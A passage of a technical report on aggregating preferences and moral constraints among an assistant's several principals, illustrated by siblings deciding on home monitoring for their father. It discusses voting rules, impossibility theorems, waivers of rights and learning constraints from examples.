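The father's own constraint is also harder to defend if he wants all three devices himself, because everyone then agrees, including the people affected. Refusing would then require a different reason, for example that he doesn't understand what the assistant would read, or that he is afraid to say no to his children. Without such a reason, it seems better to let his consent lift the constraint than to protect him from something he has chosen.

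Even when a constraint is justified, the assistant should still choose well among the other seven outcomes. Suppose all three siblings want every device on but care most about the messages, then about location, and least about the camera. The constraint forbids "all three on", so the best permitted outcome for all of them is location and messages. But if they vote on location first, then camera, then messages, CLA returns location and camera, which every sibling likes least of the three pairs.

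Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that efficiency (respecting unanimous preferences) can fail for the whole sequence even if each separate vote satisfies it. They also prove that, when there is only one voter, no permitted outcome dominates the result of CLA. This offers limited reassurance because, as with consent and speed, a CP-net with no arrows leaves the two pairs of devices unranked, so neither dominates the other.

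Majority voting can break the Pareto condition even without a constraint. If, in the original ballots, each sibling's objection to the device they left out outweighs their wish for the other two, each would rather have no monitoring than all three devices. Yet voting on each device separately switches on all three, which violates both the siblings' unanimous preference and the constraint. Lukasiewicz and Malizia (2018) note that some dependencies between features can also lead sequential voting to sub-optimal outcomes.

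### Giving the constraint a vote

The remaining option is to represent the constraint as an extra voter, or "dummy agent". It is hard to say how this agent should vote on individual devices, because the constraint forbids a combination of settings and doesn't favour either setting of any one device.

Suppose the dummy agent votes against all three devices. With the original ballots, each device then ties at two votes to two. If a device needs at least half the votes, all three are on and the father has no protection. If it needs more than half, all three are off. The siblings would probably accept any pair of devices, but neither rule turns on exactly two.

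Sequential voting suits the dummy agent better because it can abstain on location and the camera, then vote against reading the messages only if both are on. If Ben and Cai have dropped their statement, they tie with the other two on the last vote, so the father is safe if ties go against monitoring. But a fourth sibling who wanted the messages read would break the tie. A finite penalty has the same weakness in a large group.

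### A more moral voter and a worse result

Rossi uses *monotonicity* to mean that a more moral voter should lead to a more moral choice. She gives no proof that any voting rule meets this condition.

Plurality voting, in which the option with the most first places wins, does not. Suppose nine relatives choose between three plans for the father's care, and the moral order is $a$, then $b$, then $c$. Five relatives favour $b$ and four favour $c$. Then two of the five become convinced that $a$ is right:

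| | Votes for $a$ | Votes for $b$ | Votes for $c$ | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 0 | 5 | 4 | $b$ |
| After | 2 | 3 | 4 | $c$ |

Two people have improved their preferences, and the group has gone from the second-best plan to the worst. Rossi's property concerns a single change of mind, but one of these two must have made the result worse. After the first change, $b$ and $c$ are tied at four votes each. If the tie goes to $c$, the first change made the result worse, and if it goes to $b$, the second one did.

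Plurality is monotone in the usual sense, meaning extra support for the winner never makes it lose. Rossi's property is stronger, because someone who moves from $b$ to $a$ takes support away from the winner.

Other rules handle this case better. If the four supporters of $c$ stay as they are and the other five all prefer $b$ to $c$, then $b$ beats $c$ by five votes to four in a direct comparison both before and after the change. After the change, $b$ also beats $a$ by seven to two. Another rule lines up everyone's favourites from most to least moral and chooses the middle one. This gives $b$ in both cases, and moving one favourite towards the moral end can never shift the middle towards the less moral end. But this rule requires a complete moral order and ignores everything except favourites.

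A further problem arises if "more moral" means closer to the moral order, counting reversed pairs as before. Let the moral order be $a, b, c, d$, and consider a group with a single member. Her order is first $b, d, c, a$, which reverses four pairs, and later $c, a, b, d$, which reverses only two. By this measure she has become more moral, but her favourite has changed from $b$ to the less moral $c$. Any rule that gives a single person what she most wants will therefore lack the property. The property is achievable only if "more moral" is defined so that a person's preferences can't improve while their favourite gets worse.

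If $c$ is impermissible and the assistant removes it before a plurality vote, no change of mind can result in $c$ being chosen. Plurality voting still lacks the property, even with this filter.

### Computing the result

Voting device by device is fast, but the siblings could instead use their CP-nets to compare complete outcomes. Rossi, Venable and Walsh introduced this approach in *mCP nets*. An *mCP-net* is a collection of $m$ CP-nets, one for each person, and each person votes on whether one outcome is better than another according to their own net. The siblings don't have to agree on an order of features.

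*More Complexity Results about Reasoning over (m)CP-nets* (Malizia, 2018) describes several ways of counting these votes and how computationally hard each one is. These results apply to nets with two-valued features, no cycles and a limited number of paths between features.

| Rule | One outcome beats another if | Difficulty of checking this | Difficulty of finding out if any outcome is unbeaten |
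| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority | more than half prefer it | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| Max | its supporters outnumber those who prefer the other, and also those whose nets leave the pair unranked | $\Theta_2^P$-complete | $\Sigma_3^P$-complete |
| Rank | its total rank is lower | P-complete | none, since there always is one |

Computer scientists believe that problems complete for $\Theta_2^P$, $\Sigma_2^P$ and $\Sigma_3^P$ are progressively harder than NP-complete ones. P-complete problems take polynomial time, though parallel computers probably can't speed them up much. Under the Pareto rule, one outcome beats another if everybody prefers it. In the introduction, Malizia describes checking this as co-NP-complete. This is presumably a slip, because with one person it is an ordinary dominance query, which is NP-complete.

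Rank voting takes by far the least computation of the rules, but it works badly for the father. In a net without cycles, an outcome's rank for each person is the number of features on which it differs from that person's favourite. The forbidden outcome, "all three on", differs from each sibling's favourite in one feature, so it wins with the lowest total, 3. Each pair of devices totals 4, each single device 5 and no monitoring 6.

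"All three on" wins under rank voting even if every sibling's net includes the statement about leaving the messages unread, because rank voting uses only the siblings' favourites and the statement doesn't change those. The majority rule does use the statement, which makes every net rank "location and camera" above "all three on", so the forbidden outcome loses that comparison three to nothing. If the designers want rank voting because it takes little computation, they have to remove the forbidden outcome first. The three pairs of devices then tie, and the siblings can draw lots without anyone controlling an agenda.

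Another approach is to merge everyone's nets into one and use it for all later decisions. Ali, Yang and Zilles (2023), in *Approximation Algorithms for Preference Aggregation Using CP-Nets*, look for the net that disagrees least with the originals on *swaps*, pairs of outcomes that differ in one feature. Even with this limited measure, the best merged net can be exponentially larger than the originals, so no algorithm can always write it down in polynomial time.

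A simple approximation is to adopt whichever of the original nets disagrees least with the others. This never produces more than twice the minimum disagreement. Ali and colleagues also give an improved algorithm that handles one feature at a time. It finds the best table for each set of parents that somebody's net uses for that feature, then keeps the best of these tables. The result is never worse than copying the best original table, and on some problems it is optimal while copying produces nearly twice the minimum disagreement.

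Ali, Ogundare and colleagues (2025), in *Approximation Ratio for Preference Aggregation Using Tree CP-Nets*, prove a better guarantee for nets in which no feature has more than one parent. In these nets, copying the best original table for each feature gives at most 4/3 of the minimum disagreement. A rule that links two features, such as "send a notice if location is on", needs only one parent. The siblings' statement about the messages needs two, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

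These guarantees cover only how closely the merged net matches the siblings' preferences, not whether it respects a constraint. Suppose the siblings' preferences about the three devices are independent of one another. Copying the best table for each device gives a net with 12 disagreements, the minimum, but its best outcome is to have all three devices on, which is forbidden. Copying one sibling's entire net gives 16 disagreements, a third more, but its best outcome is that sibling's favourite and therefore satisfies the constraint.

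## When the principals disagree about the constraint

Suppose Ana thinks it would be wrong to put a camera in her father's home, but her siblings Ben and Cai don't. In Rossi's diagram of a moral group decision, each agent has a moral order as well as preferences. The assistant could combine the siblings' moral orders first and their preferences afterwards. Or it could merge each sibling's moral order and preferences into one ranking and then hold a single vote.

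### Two votes or one

These procedures can give different results. Suppose the choice is between a camera and location sharing:

| | Thinks the camera is wrong | Wants | Choice when conscience comes first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | yes | camera | location |
| Ben | no | camera | camera |
| Cai | no | location | location |

If the assistant takes a moral vote first, the camera passes by two to one and then wins the vote on preferences by two to one. If the siblings vote only once and each puts conscience first, location sharing wins by two to one. The results differ because of Ana. With two votes, the others override her moral objection, and her preference then counts in the camera's favor, although she would never have acted on that preference herself.

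This is a good argument for merging first, because everyone then casts a vote they can endorse. But a merged vote doesn't record anyone's reasons. Cai may dislike the camera only because it is ugly, and his vote counts as much as Ana's moral objection. Holding two votes separates moral objections from matters of taste, so the assistant can explain why it excluded an option. It also allows different people to take part in each vote, so the father could vote on what his children may do to him even though he has no say in what they want. On balance two votes seem better, provided that Ana learns the result of the moral vote and can then vote against the camera anyway.

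### A veto for everyone

The simplest way to combine moral orders is to exclude every option that any principal considers wrong. Then nobody has to take part in something they think is wrong, and a protection holds even if only one principal cares about it, so Ana alone could keep the camera out.

When every principal has a veto, few options may remain. If each of $n$ principals independently forbids 10% of the options, the share that remains is $0.9^n$ on average. Ten principals leave about 35% of the options, and thirty leave about 4%. With only eight options to choose from, there is a 71% chance that thirty principals would leave none. Real groups would leave more, because their members' moral views overlap. If all thirty forbid the same 10%, the other 90% remain.

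But two people are enough to cause a deadlock. Ana might forbid every device that watches her father, and Cai might forbid leaving him without one. Somebody can also veto doing nothing, so the assistant can't treat it as a safe default. And as with pooled soft constraints, the assistant could mistake a dislike for a moral objection.

### Voting on the rules

A majority vote on each constraint prevents one person from blocking everything. It may also be more reliable than any single sibling. If each sibling independently has a 70% chance of being right about a moral question, the majority has a 78.4% chance. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general version of this result in the 18th century.

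The siblings' errors are unlikely to be independent. All three would gain from a camera that only their father has to live with, so they may be too quick to approve it. A majority of the principals could also harm a minority. For example, Ana and Ben could vote to share everyone's location, and Cai would lose his privacy.

A majority can also adopt rules that no option satisfies. Suppose only a camera or a wrist sensor can detect a fall, and the siblings vote on three rules:

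| Rule | Ana | Ben | Cai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He must have a way to detect falls | yes | yes | no |
| No camera | no | yes | yes |
| No wrist sensor | yes | no | yes |

Each sibling's rules allow an option: the camera for Ana, the sensor for Ben, and no device for Cai. But every rule passes by two votes to one, and together the rules exclude every option.

Perhaps the siblings should submit moral rankings instead of verdicts. The legal scholar Matthew Adler studied such rankings in "Aggregating Moral Preferences" (2016). He considered theories in which moral facts depend on what idealised advisers would prefer, and asked what follows if the advisers disagree. According to George and Ozaki in *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements* (2025), he argues that preferences suit moral aggregation better than judgments do.

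Rankings have their own version of the problem, though. These fit the siblings' rules:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | camera | sensor | neither |
| Ben | sensor | neither | camera |
| Cai | neither | camera | sensor |

The majority's ranking is circular because two of the three principals prefer the camera to the sensor, two prefer the sensor to having neither, and two prefer having neither to the camera.

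Replacing majority voting with another rule doesn't solve this in general. The economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn any set of complete individual rankings of three or more options into one complete, transitive ranking. In 1951 he proved that no such rule meets all of these conditions:

- The rule satisfies the Pareto condition.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
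- No single person's ranking always prevails.

Arrow's theorem therefore rules out a general recipe for merging the siblings' moral orders into one complete moral order, but it allows an order with gaps. The assistant could rank one option above another only when all the siblings do, which meets all three conditions. For the rankings in the table, though, it would not rank any option above another. The theorem also does not rule out methods that use more information than rankings contain, such as how wrong each sibling thinks an option is.

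### Treating disagreement as uncertainty

One such method comes from philosophers' work on *moral uncertainty*, which concerns what a person should do when she doesn't know which moral theory is true. The assistant could treat each sibling's moral view as a theory and give each one a third of its confidence. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) describes a standard approach, in which an AI maximises *expected choiceworthiness*:

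$$\sum_i C(T_i)\, CW_i(a)$$

$C(T_i)$ is the confidence in theory $T_i$, and $CW_i(a)$ is how choiceworthy action $a$ is according to that theory. This method protects minorities better than majority voting does because it takes into account how serious an objection is. If the camera scores −10 on Ana's view and +2 on each of the other two views, the assistant rejects it, although two of the three people approve.

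The calculation needs numbers on a common scale. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* distinguishes theories whose numbers can be compared, theories whose numbers can't, and theories that only rank options. A CP-net only ranks options, and as *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) points out, ranks can't be multiplied by probabilities.

The philosopher William MacAskill proposed using the *Borda count* for such theories, which gives an option one point for every option it beats. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) cites this as a principled conversion but works only with numerical theories. An option's points depend on which other options are on the list. Suppose Ana and Ben think location sharing is morally better than a camera, and Cai thinks the opposite. Location sharing wins by two points to one. Cai then adds two more cameras, which everyone ranks just below the original one.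 Location sharing now gets 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 points and the original camera gets 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so Cai's preferred option wins because he added two cameras that nobody ranks first.

The Borda count also turns an absolute prohibition into a difference of a few points. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* mentions the view that many theories that seem only to rank options actually have lexical priorities, which the Borda count would lose.

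*Exceeding Expectations* suggests stochastic dominance instead, the principle that Tarsney applied to the promise to paint Petunia's house. It needs no numbers, but it does need grades that mean the same in every theory:

| | Ana | Ben | Cai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location | fine | fine | minor wrong |
| Camera | minor wrong | fine | serious wrong |
| Messages | fine | fine | serious wrong |
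| Daily phone calls | minor wrong | minor wrong | minor wrong |

Location sharing dominates the camera because more siblings consider it fine and more consider it at worst a minor wrong. But neither reading the messages nor daily phone calls dominates the other, because two siblings see nothing wrong with reading the messages and one considers it a serious wrong. The principle therefore doesn't rank these two options, even though this is the kind of dispute in which a minority most needs protection.

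Some designers want the weights of the theories to depend on the context, so that, for example, rules about consent count for more in medical decisions. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proves that certain methods of this kind can overturn a unanimous verdict. This can happen when the weights differ between options. Suppose Ana's theory gives location sharing 7 and the camera 6, and Ben's gives them 2 and 1. Both favour location sharing, but if the assistant uses Ana's theory to score the camera and Ben's to score location sharing, the camera wins by 6 to 2.

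### The Jiminy Advisor

Counting and weighing ignore people's reasons. In *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) propose a program that compares those reasons. The stakeholders may include a device's users, its manufacturer, the law and anyone else the device affects. They can't answer questions in real time, as *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) notes, so someone has to write down their norms in advance as duties, permissions and definitions of the form "this counts as that".

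An *argument* applies one or more norms to the known facts. Arguments defeat one another when their conclusions conflict, unless the attacking argument has lower priority. The program looks for the largest sets of arguments that are free of internal defeats and can answer every attack from outside. If the duties in all these sets are compatible, it recommends them. If not, it moves to the next of four levels:

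1. It considers each stakeholder's norms separately and compares the results.
2. It puts everyone's arguments together, so that one stakeholder's argument can defeat another's.
3. It pools the norms themselves, so that a single argument can use norms from several stakeholders.
4. It applies its own rules about which stakeholder has priority in the situation.

Liao and colleagues' main example is a smart speaker that records signs of a grave danger to society. Its user wants it to protect privacy but also to report such dangers. The law requires the speaker to act lawfully and firms that do business in Norway to comply with the GDPR, the European data protection law. The manufacturer wants the speaker to collect data without permission when there is a danger. The manufacturer also defines being registered in Norway as doing business there.

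| Level | Duties that can stand together |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | protect privacy (user); obey the law (law); collect data without permission (manufacturer) |
| 2 | collect data and report the danger; *or* protect privacy |
| 3 | obey the law, comply with the GDPR and report; *or* collect data and report; *or* comply with the GDPR and protect privacy |
| 4 | obey the law, comply with the GDPR and report |

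At level 3, the manufacturer's definition combines with the legal rule to produce a duty to comply with the GDPR, which neither stakeholder's norms imply alone. Here the new duty only adds another conflict. When Liao and colleagues instead replace the GDPR rule with a legal permission not to protect privacy, level 3 settles the dispute without ranking the stakeholders.

The design has advantages for the siblings. Their father could be a stakeholder with norms of his own. The program can also explain a recommendation by listing the arguments for it and showing what defeated the others. In a shorter version of *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao and colleagues argue against having designers settle every dispute before a device goes on sale, because stakeholders change over the device's lifetime and the program keeps track of who supported which decision.

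But in the main example, the program reaches a decision only because of two rules at level 4. The law outranks the manufacturer when a device collects data, and it outranks the user when there is a grave danger. If the rules had ranked the user first, the program would have recommended protecting privacy. Liao and colleagues take these rules as given, so the siblings would still have to agree on who has priority. Someone also has to list which duties conflict. In the example, obeying the law is listed as incompatible with protecting privacy, so the program rejects protecting privacy even though it recommends complying with a privacy law.

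The treatment of permissions is more worrying, because permissions represent exceptions and so defeat duties, even another stakeholder's. Once any conflict takes the program past level 1, Ben could defeat his father's rule against reading his messages by submitting a norm that permits reading them. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018) warned in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, which describes an earlier version of the design, that a user who submits norms after seeing everyone else's may have an unfair advantage. They suggested that social choice theory might help, but left the problem open.

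### What both sides could accept

Instead of deciding who wins, the assistant could look for something that the siblings all accept. George and Ozaki define a *middle ground* between people who each make statements such as "I prefer $a$ to $b$". It is a set of statements that meets five conditions:

- It is consistent, and it isn't true on every possible view.
- If everyone's statements are consistent together, it is equivalent to all of them.
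- None of its statements contradicts any single statement that anyone made.
- Each of its statements follows from somebody's view.
- It is as strong as the other conditions allow.

George and Ozaki prove that a middle ground may not exist, and their proof fits the example of the father's medical records. Suppose only consent matters to Ana and only speed matters to Ben. Everything that follows from Ana's view then either contradicts Ben's or is true on every possible view. Even without a middle ground, the siblings may still have an acceptable option, because both accept that a quick transfer with consent is at least as good as any other. The definition of a middle ground excludes this shared judgment because it holds on every view under consideration, but the assistant could act on it whenever such a transfer is possible.

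There may also be several middle grounds that contradict one another. Suppose Ana thinks privacy matters more than cost and safety more than speed, and Ben disagrees on both. "Private and safe is better than cheap and quick" follows from Ana's view. It conflicts with Ben's two statements together, but not with either one alone, so it can be part of a middle ground. The opposite statement can be part of another by the same reasoning. Each is one sibling's opinion, and the siblings would hardly see either as a compromise.

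Another approach uses a principle from moral philosophy to choose between people's wishes. Woodgate (2023), in *Ethical Principles for Reasoning about Value Preferences*, simulated a smart heating system that applied several such principles to its users' preferences. Under *maximin*, the system chooses the option that is best for whoever ends up worst off, while under *egalitarianism* it chooses the most equal distribution. If one setting gives four people comfort levels of 9, 9, 9 and 4 and another gives everybody 3, the system chooses the first under maximin and the second under egalitarianism. In Woodgate's preliminary results, maximin produced the highest payoffs and egalitarianism the fairest distribution.

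Woodgate and Nirav Ajmeri later combined several principles in one agent. *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports that simulated societies of these agents harvested berries more fairly and sustainably than societies that followed a single principle. It also reports that the two researchers found 21 moral principles already in use in computer science. The siblings would have to decide which of these to use and how to measure success, and they might disagree about that as much as about the camera. Principles that only compare payoffs also can't forbid an act outright. If Ben's anxiety made him the worst off of the four, maximin could favour reading his father's messages to reassure him.

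### Testing the whole system

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, suggest a way to test an AI system's treatment of disagreement, whatever method it uses. They model the system as a function

$$f(X, P_1, \dots, P_n) = Y$$

where $X$ is the request, $P_i$ is what stakeholder $i$ states as a preference, and $Y$ is the response. Everyone whom the system affects is a stakeholder, except the company that controls it, because the company decides what $f$ is. For a given request, the system is then a voting rule, and researchers can test whether it has the properties that theorists look for in voting rules. These include:

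- *Participation*: stating a preference never gives a stakeholder a worse response than staying silent. (The printed formula has the comparison the wrong way round.)
- *Unanimity*: the system satisfies the Pareto condition.
- *The majority criterion*: if more than half prefer one possible response to another, the system doesn't give the other.

No complex AI system will always have these properties, so Bachmann and colleagues propose counting how often a system violates them. One test compares the system's response with the one it would have given without any stakeholder input. If every stakeholder prefers the second, consulting them has made things worse. The siblings' assistant could run this check on each request with little extra work. Bachmann and colleagues present no experiments.

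The model has a single preference $P_i$ for each stakeholder, so it does not separate Ana's moral objection from Cai's dislike of ugly cameras. An assistant could also fully meet the majority criterion by letting the siblings outvote their father every time. Bachmann and colleagues question whether a system should treat all stakeholders alike, since it may affect some more than others. They also discuss fairness over time, under which a quarter of the stakeholders should influence at least a quarter of the decisions, but that share of the decisions about his own home would protect the father poorly.

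### The prude and the book

Amartya Sen showed in "The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal" (1970) that unanimity, which looks like the least controversial of these properties, can conflict with even very modest individual rights. In his example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Mr A, a prude, would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than expose Mr B to it. Mr B would enjoy reading it, but would get even more enjoyment from the thought of Mr A having to read it.

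| | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mr A | nobody reads it | A reads it | B reads it |
| Mr B | A reads it | B reads it | nobody reads it |

Suppose each man has the final say on whether he reads the book or nobody does. Mr A would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so "nobody" ranks above "A reads it". Mr B would rather read it himself than have nobody read it, so "B reads it" ranks above "nobody". But both men prefer "A reads it" to "B reads it", so every option ranks below another. Sen proved that no procedure can both respect unanimity and give at least two people the final say over one pair of options each, if it must also rank the options for every possible set of preferences and always leave one unbeaten.

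Unanimity conflicted with protecting the father because the siblings' preferences left him out. Sen's case already counts everyone's preferences, so giving everyone a vote would not resolve the conflict there. An assistant that gives each sibling control over some private matter has to be ready to act against a unanimous preference.

In this case, unanimity seems to have the weaker claim, since the men agree only because each wants to control what the other reads. The alternative is to let them waive their rights. If Mr A refuses to read the book, Mr B will read it, which Mr A thinks is worse than reading it himself. Mr A might therefore agree to read it, and both men would prefer that outcome. However, somebody would have to make sure that he did, which would be more intrusive than anything the rights were supposed to prevent. An assistant should probably accept such a waiver but not enforce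 it against someone who changes his mind.

### Who may waive what

Waivers also help with the siblings' original disagreement, provided the designers have recorded whom each constraint protects:

| Constraint | Whom it protects | Who may waive it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Don't show Cai's location to the others | Cai | Cai |
| Don't film the father in his home | the father | the father |
| Don't read his letters to a friend | the father and the friend | both together |
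| Don't film the shared staircase | the neighbours | each neighbour, for themselves only |

Cai can give up his own privacy, but Ana and Ben can't give it up for him, even if they outvote him two to one. None of the siblings can waive a constraint that protects their father, and he can't waive one that protects his neighbours.

If the father understands the question and refuses the camera, it should stay out, even if all three siblings approve of it. Most of the methods above would instead have the assistant settle the dispute by combining the siblings' moral views. Those views matter more when the father can't answer, or when the siblings disagree about whom a constraint protects. In those cases a limited veto seems safest. Any sibling could block a new intrusion on someone who hasn't agreed to it, but nobody could block the removal of an existing one.

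## Learning constraints from examples and feedback

So far in this report, somebody has always stated the constraint, even when the siblings disagreed about it. But people often can't put a constraint into words. Cai may see at once that the assistant shouldn't forward a particular photo of his father, but be unable to give a rule that separates it from the photos he would happily share. The assistant then has to learn the constraint from examples.

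### A recommender with a teacher

*Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems* (Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) describes a film service for children. A parent marks some films as suitable or unsuitable when setting up the account, but isn't there later to check each recommendation. The children's ratings then reward the service for recommending any film they enjoy, including films their parent would forbid.

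Their program learns in two phases:

1. In the teaching phase, it sees a situation, described by a list of features $c$, and tries an action $k$. The teacher tells it whether the action is allowed. From the answers it estimates weights $\mu^e_k$, so that $\mu^e_k \cdot c$ predicts whether the action is allowed.
2. In the working phase, the teacher is gone. The program receives a reward for each action and estimates a second set of weights, $\mu_k$, to predict the rewards.

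In the second phase it chooses the action with the highest value of

$$\sigma\, (\mu_k \cdot c) + (1-\sigma)\, (\mu^e_k \cdot c)$$

The designer sets $\sigma$ between 0, where only the teacher's examples count, and 1, where only the rewards do. The program draws both sets of weights at random from the range that the evidence supports, instead of using its best estimates. This method, called *Thompson sampling*, makes the program try actions whose estimates are uncertain.

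Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the program on real film ratings from 100 users of the website MovieLens. The data contained no constraints, so they gave the users random ages and drew up a table of genres that were unsuitable for each age group. The program received one film at a time and picked a user to recommend it to. These are the results after 100,000 teaching examples with randomly chosen actions, where regret is the average reward lost compared with the best possible choice:

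| Weight on rewards ($\sigma$) | Regret | Violations in 50,000 recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.277 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.222 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.193 | 212 |
| 0.75 | 0.181 | 2,417 |
| 1 | about 0.18 | 27,654 |
| Program given the rules outright | 0.229 | 0 |

With $\sigma$ at 0.25, the learner broke no rules and did slightly better than a program that knew them all. Both obeyed the same rules, so the small difference presumably comes from how each happened to learn about the rewards. The set-up also let the program obey the rules without losing much reward. If a horror film was unsuitable for one user, the program could choose from 99 others, some of whom would probably like it nearly as much. The siblings' assistant has only one father to look after, so it can't switch to another person in this way.

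In a second test, the program had to choose a low, medium or high dose of the blood thinner warfarin, or no dose, from 39 facts about each patient. Balakrishnan and colleagues added two invented features and forbade the drug for patients who had both. With 50,000 teaching examples and $\sigma$ at 0.25, the program broke this rule about 1,500 times in 20,000 decisions. They regard this as a good result because the other learners broke it nearly 20,000 times. But the rule applied only to patients with both features, so the other learners could have broken it that often only if nearly every patient had both. If only a quarter did, the program would have broken the rule for 30% of the patients it covered.

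The number of violations also depended on the teaching method. When the program chose its actions by Thompson sampling in the teaching phase, it later made 542 violations at $\sigma = 0.25$, compared with none when it chose them at random. Balakrishnan and colleagues call this surprising. A likely reason is that Thompson sampling favors actions that the program predicts the teacher will approve, so the program rarely tries the ones the teacher would forbid. The siblings could hardly let their assistant try random actions on their father, so they would have to teach it with hypothetical cases.

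### A constraint with a dial

It may seem that a constraint with an adjustable weight is no constraint at all, but over part of its range the dial makes no difference. Suppose the program has learned the rule perfectly and scores every permitted action 1 and every forbidden one 0. It then prefers a forbidden action to a permitted one only if the extra reward $g$ satisfies

$$\sigma g > 1 - \sigma, \quad \text{or} \quad g > \frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}$$

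Rewards in this model lie between 0 and 1, so $g$ can't exceed 1. With $\sigma$ below 0.5, the program therefore never breaks the rule when a permitted action is available. At 0.75, it breaks the rule whenever the forbidden action is worth at least a third of a point more. The film results fit this pattern, with no violations at 0.25 and thousands at 0.75.

Real learners are less certain. If the program scores the permitted action 0.6 and the forbidden one 0.4, the reward needed to outweigh the rule is only a fifth as large. At $\sigma = 0.25$ it falls from 3 to 0.6, which a single sibling's reward can exceed. A rule with few examples is therefore easier to override, even though a wrong is no less serious because people rarely discuss it. As with any finite penalty, adding principals also makes the rule easier to override. The rewards of four siblings can add up to 4, which outweighs even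 a perfectly learned rule at $\sigma = 0.25$.

A designer who wants a hard limit could instead use the learned rule as a filter. The program would discard every action whose predicted chance of being allowed is too low, then choose the most rewarding of the rest. It would still make mistakes about the rule, but a larger reward could not make it choose an action that the filter had discarded.

In either design, the program gives up some reward by obeying the rule. Balakrishnan and colleagues prove an upper bound on the program's total regret. Unless the teacher's examples and the rewards favour nearly the same actions, one part of this bound grows in proportion to the number of decisions. (The printed formula adds the two sets of weights where it presumably should subtract them.) We should expect such growth if the siblings keep wanting something that the rule forbids.

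### Pac-Man and the ghosts

In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) extended the idea from single-step tasks, such as recommending a film, to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to act over many steps. They used the game Pac-Man, in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. After swallowing a special capsule, the player can eat the ghosts too, for 200 points each. Noothigattu and colleagues made eating ghosts the forbidden act, but conveyed this to the learner only through 100 demonstrations. Another program generated the demonstrations. It had been trained with a heavy penalty for eating ghosts, and it made a random move 3% of the time to imitate human error.

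*Inverse reinforcement learning* works backwards from behaviour to the rewards that would explain it. From the demonstrations, it inferred these values:

| Event | Points in the game | Inferred reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eating a dot | 10 | 2.84 |
| Winning | 500 | 55.07 |
| Eating a ghost | 200 | −970.59 |
| Losing | −500 | −234.34 |

A policy trained on the inferred rewards ate only 0.03 ghosts per game and averaged 1,269 points. A policy trained on the game's own points averaged 1,676. An *orchestrator* decided at each step which of the two should play. With a moderate weight on the constraint, it learned to use the points-trained policy until Pac-Man could eat ghosts, then the constrained policy until the danger of eating one had passed. An observer can see which policy is in control at any moment.

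Here the dial, $\lambda$, is the weight on the inferred rewards, so a higher setting favours the constraint. When $\lambda$ was at most 0.215, Pac-Man ate many ghosts, and above 0.22 he ate almost none. A rough calculation explains the jump. Noothigattu and colleagues rescale the inferred rewards to about the same overall size as the game's points, which puts the value of eating a ghost near −930. Counting only immediate rewards, a ghost is then worth

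$$200(1-\lambda) - 930\lambda$$

which reaches zero when $\lambda$ is about 0.18. (The orchestrator also considers later rewards, so the actual turning point differs a little.) Every ghost has the same price, so they all stop being worth eating at the same setting. In the film test, gains varied from one recommendation to the next, and violations increased gradually. A designer can't rely on gradual change, however. In a task like Pac-Man, a weight slightly too low produces an agent that breaks the rule as often as it can.

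### Habits that look like duties

In the table, eating dots and winning also have inferred rewards. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object that this mixes moral penalties with the ordinary aims of the game. They argue that without a separate moral standard, there is no principled basis for calling Pac-Man's behaviour moral or immoral.

Mixing preferences with moral constraints has practical consequences. Suppose Cai shows the assistant how to look after his father. He always phones before noon, because he works in the afternoon, and he never opens his father's letters, because they are private. The two patterns are equally regular, so the assistant could learn that phoning after noon is forbidden, or that opening letters is merely unusual.

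More demonstrations may not help. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) notes that many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Ben, for example, may leave the letters unopened only because they bore him. In one of the paper's two simulated tests, drivers choose routes through a road network inspired by Shanghai's, and correlations between values make it harder to learn what a driver cares about. If the safest route is usually also the quickest, it is hard to tell from a driver's choice of that route whether they care more about safety or speed.

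Knoks and Slavkovik prefer a design by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which gives each value its own reward function and ranks the values. The agent maximises the highest-ranked value first, then the next, and so on. Their first reservation is that the ranking is the same in every situation, although a promise might matter more than someone's welfare in one case and less in another. Their second is that the design counts the agent's own task as an ethical value, which may rank above some of the others. They would find it more natural to put the task last. For the siblings, this would be the strict form of moral priority, so they would have a choice only when several options tied on all the values above the task.

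Examples also leave out reasons. Knoks and Slavkovik note that an agent trained on human feedback can justify a decision only by saying that it maximised the reward. If Ben asked why the assistant refused to forward a photo, the answer "it resembles photos that Cai rejected" would be accurate but would do little to justify the refusal.

### Costs and principles for language models

Developers usually train language models on people's comparisons of two responses. If these comparisons produce a single score, a very helpful response can make up for some harm. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, therefore asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They trained a reward model $R$ on the first set of judgements and a cost model $C$ on the second, then trained the language model to solve

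$$\max \; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le b$$

where $y$ is the response to a prompt $x$ and $b$ is the limit. During training, the program raises the weight on cost while the average is too high and lowers it again afterwards. This is still a dial, but the limit determines its setting.

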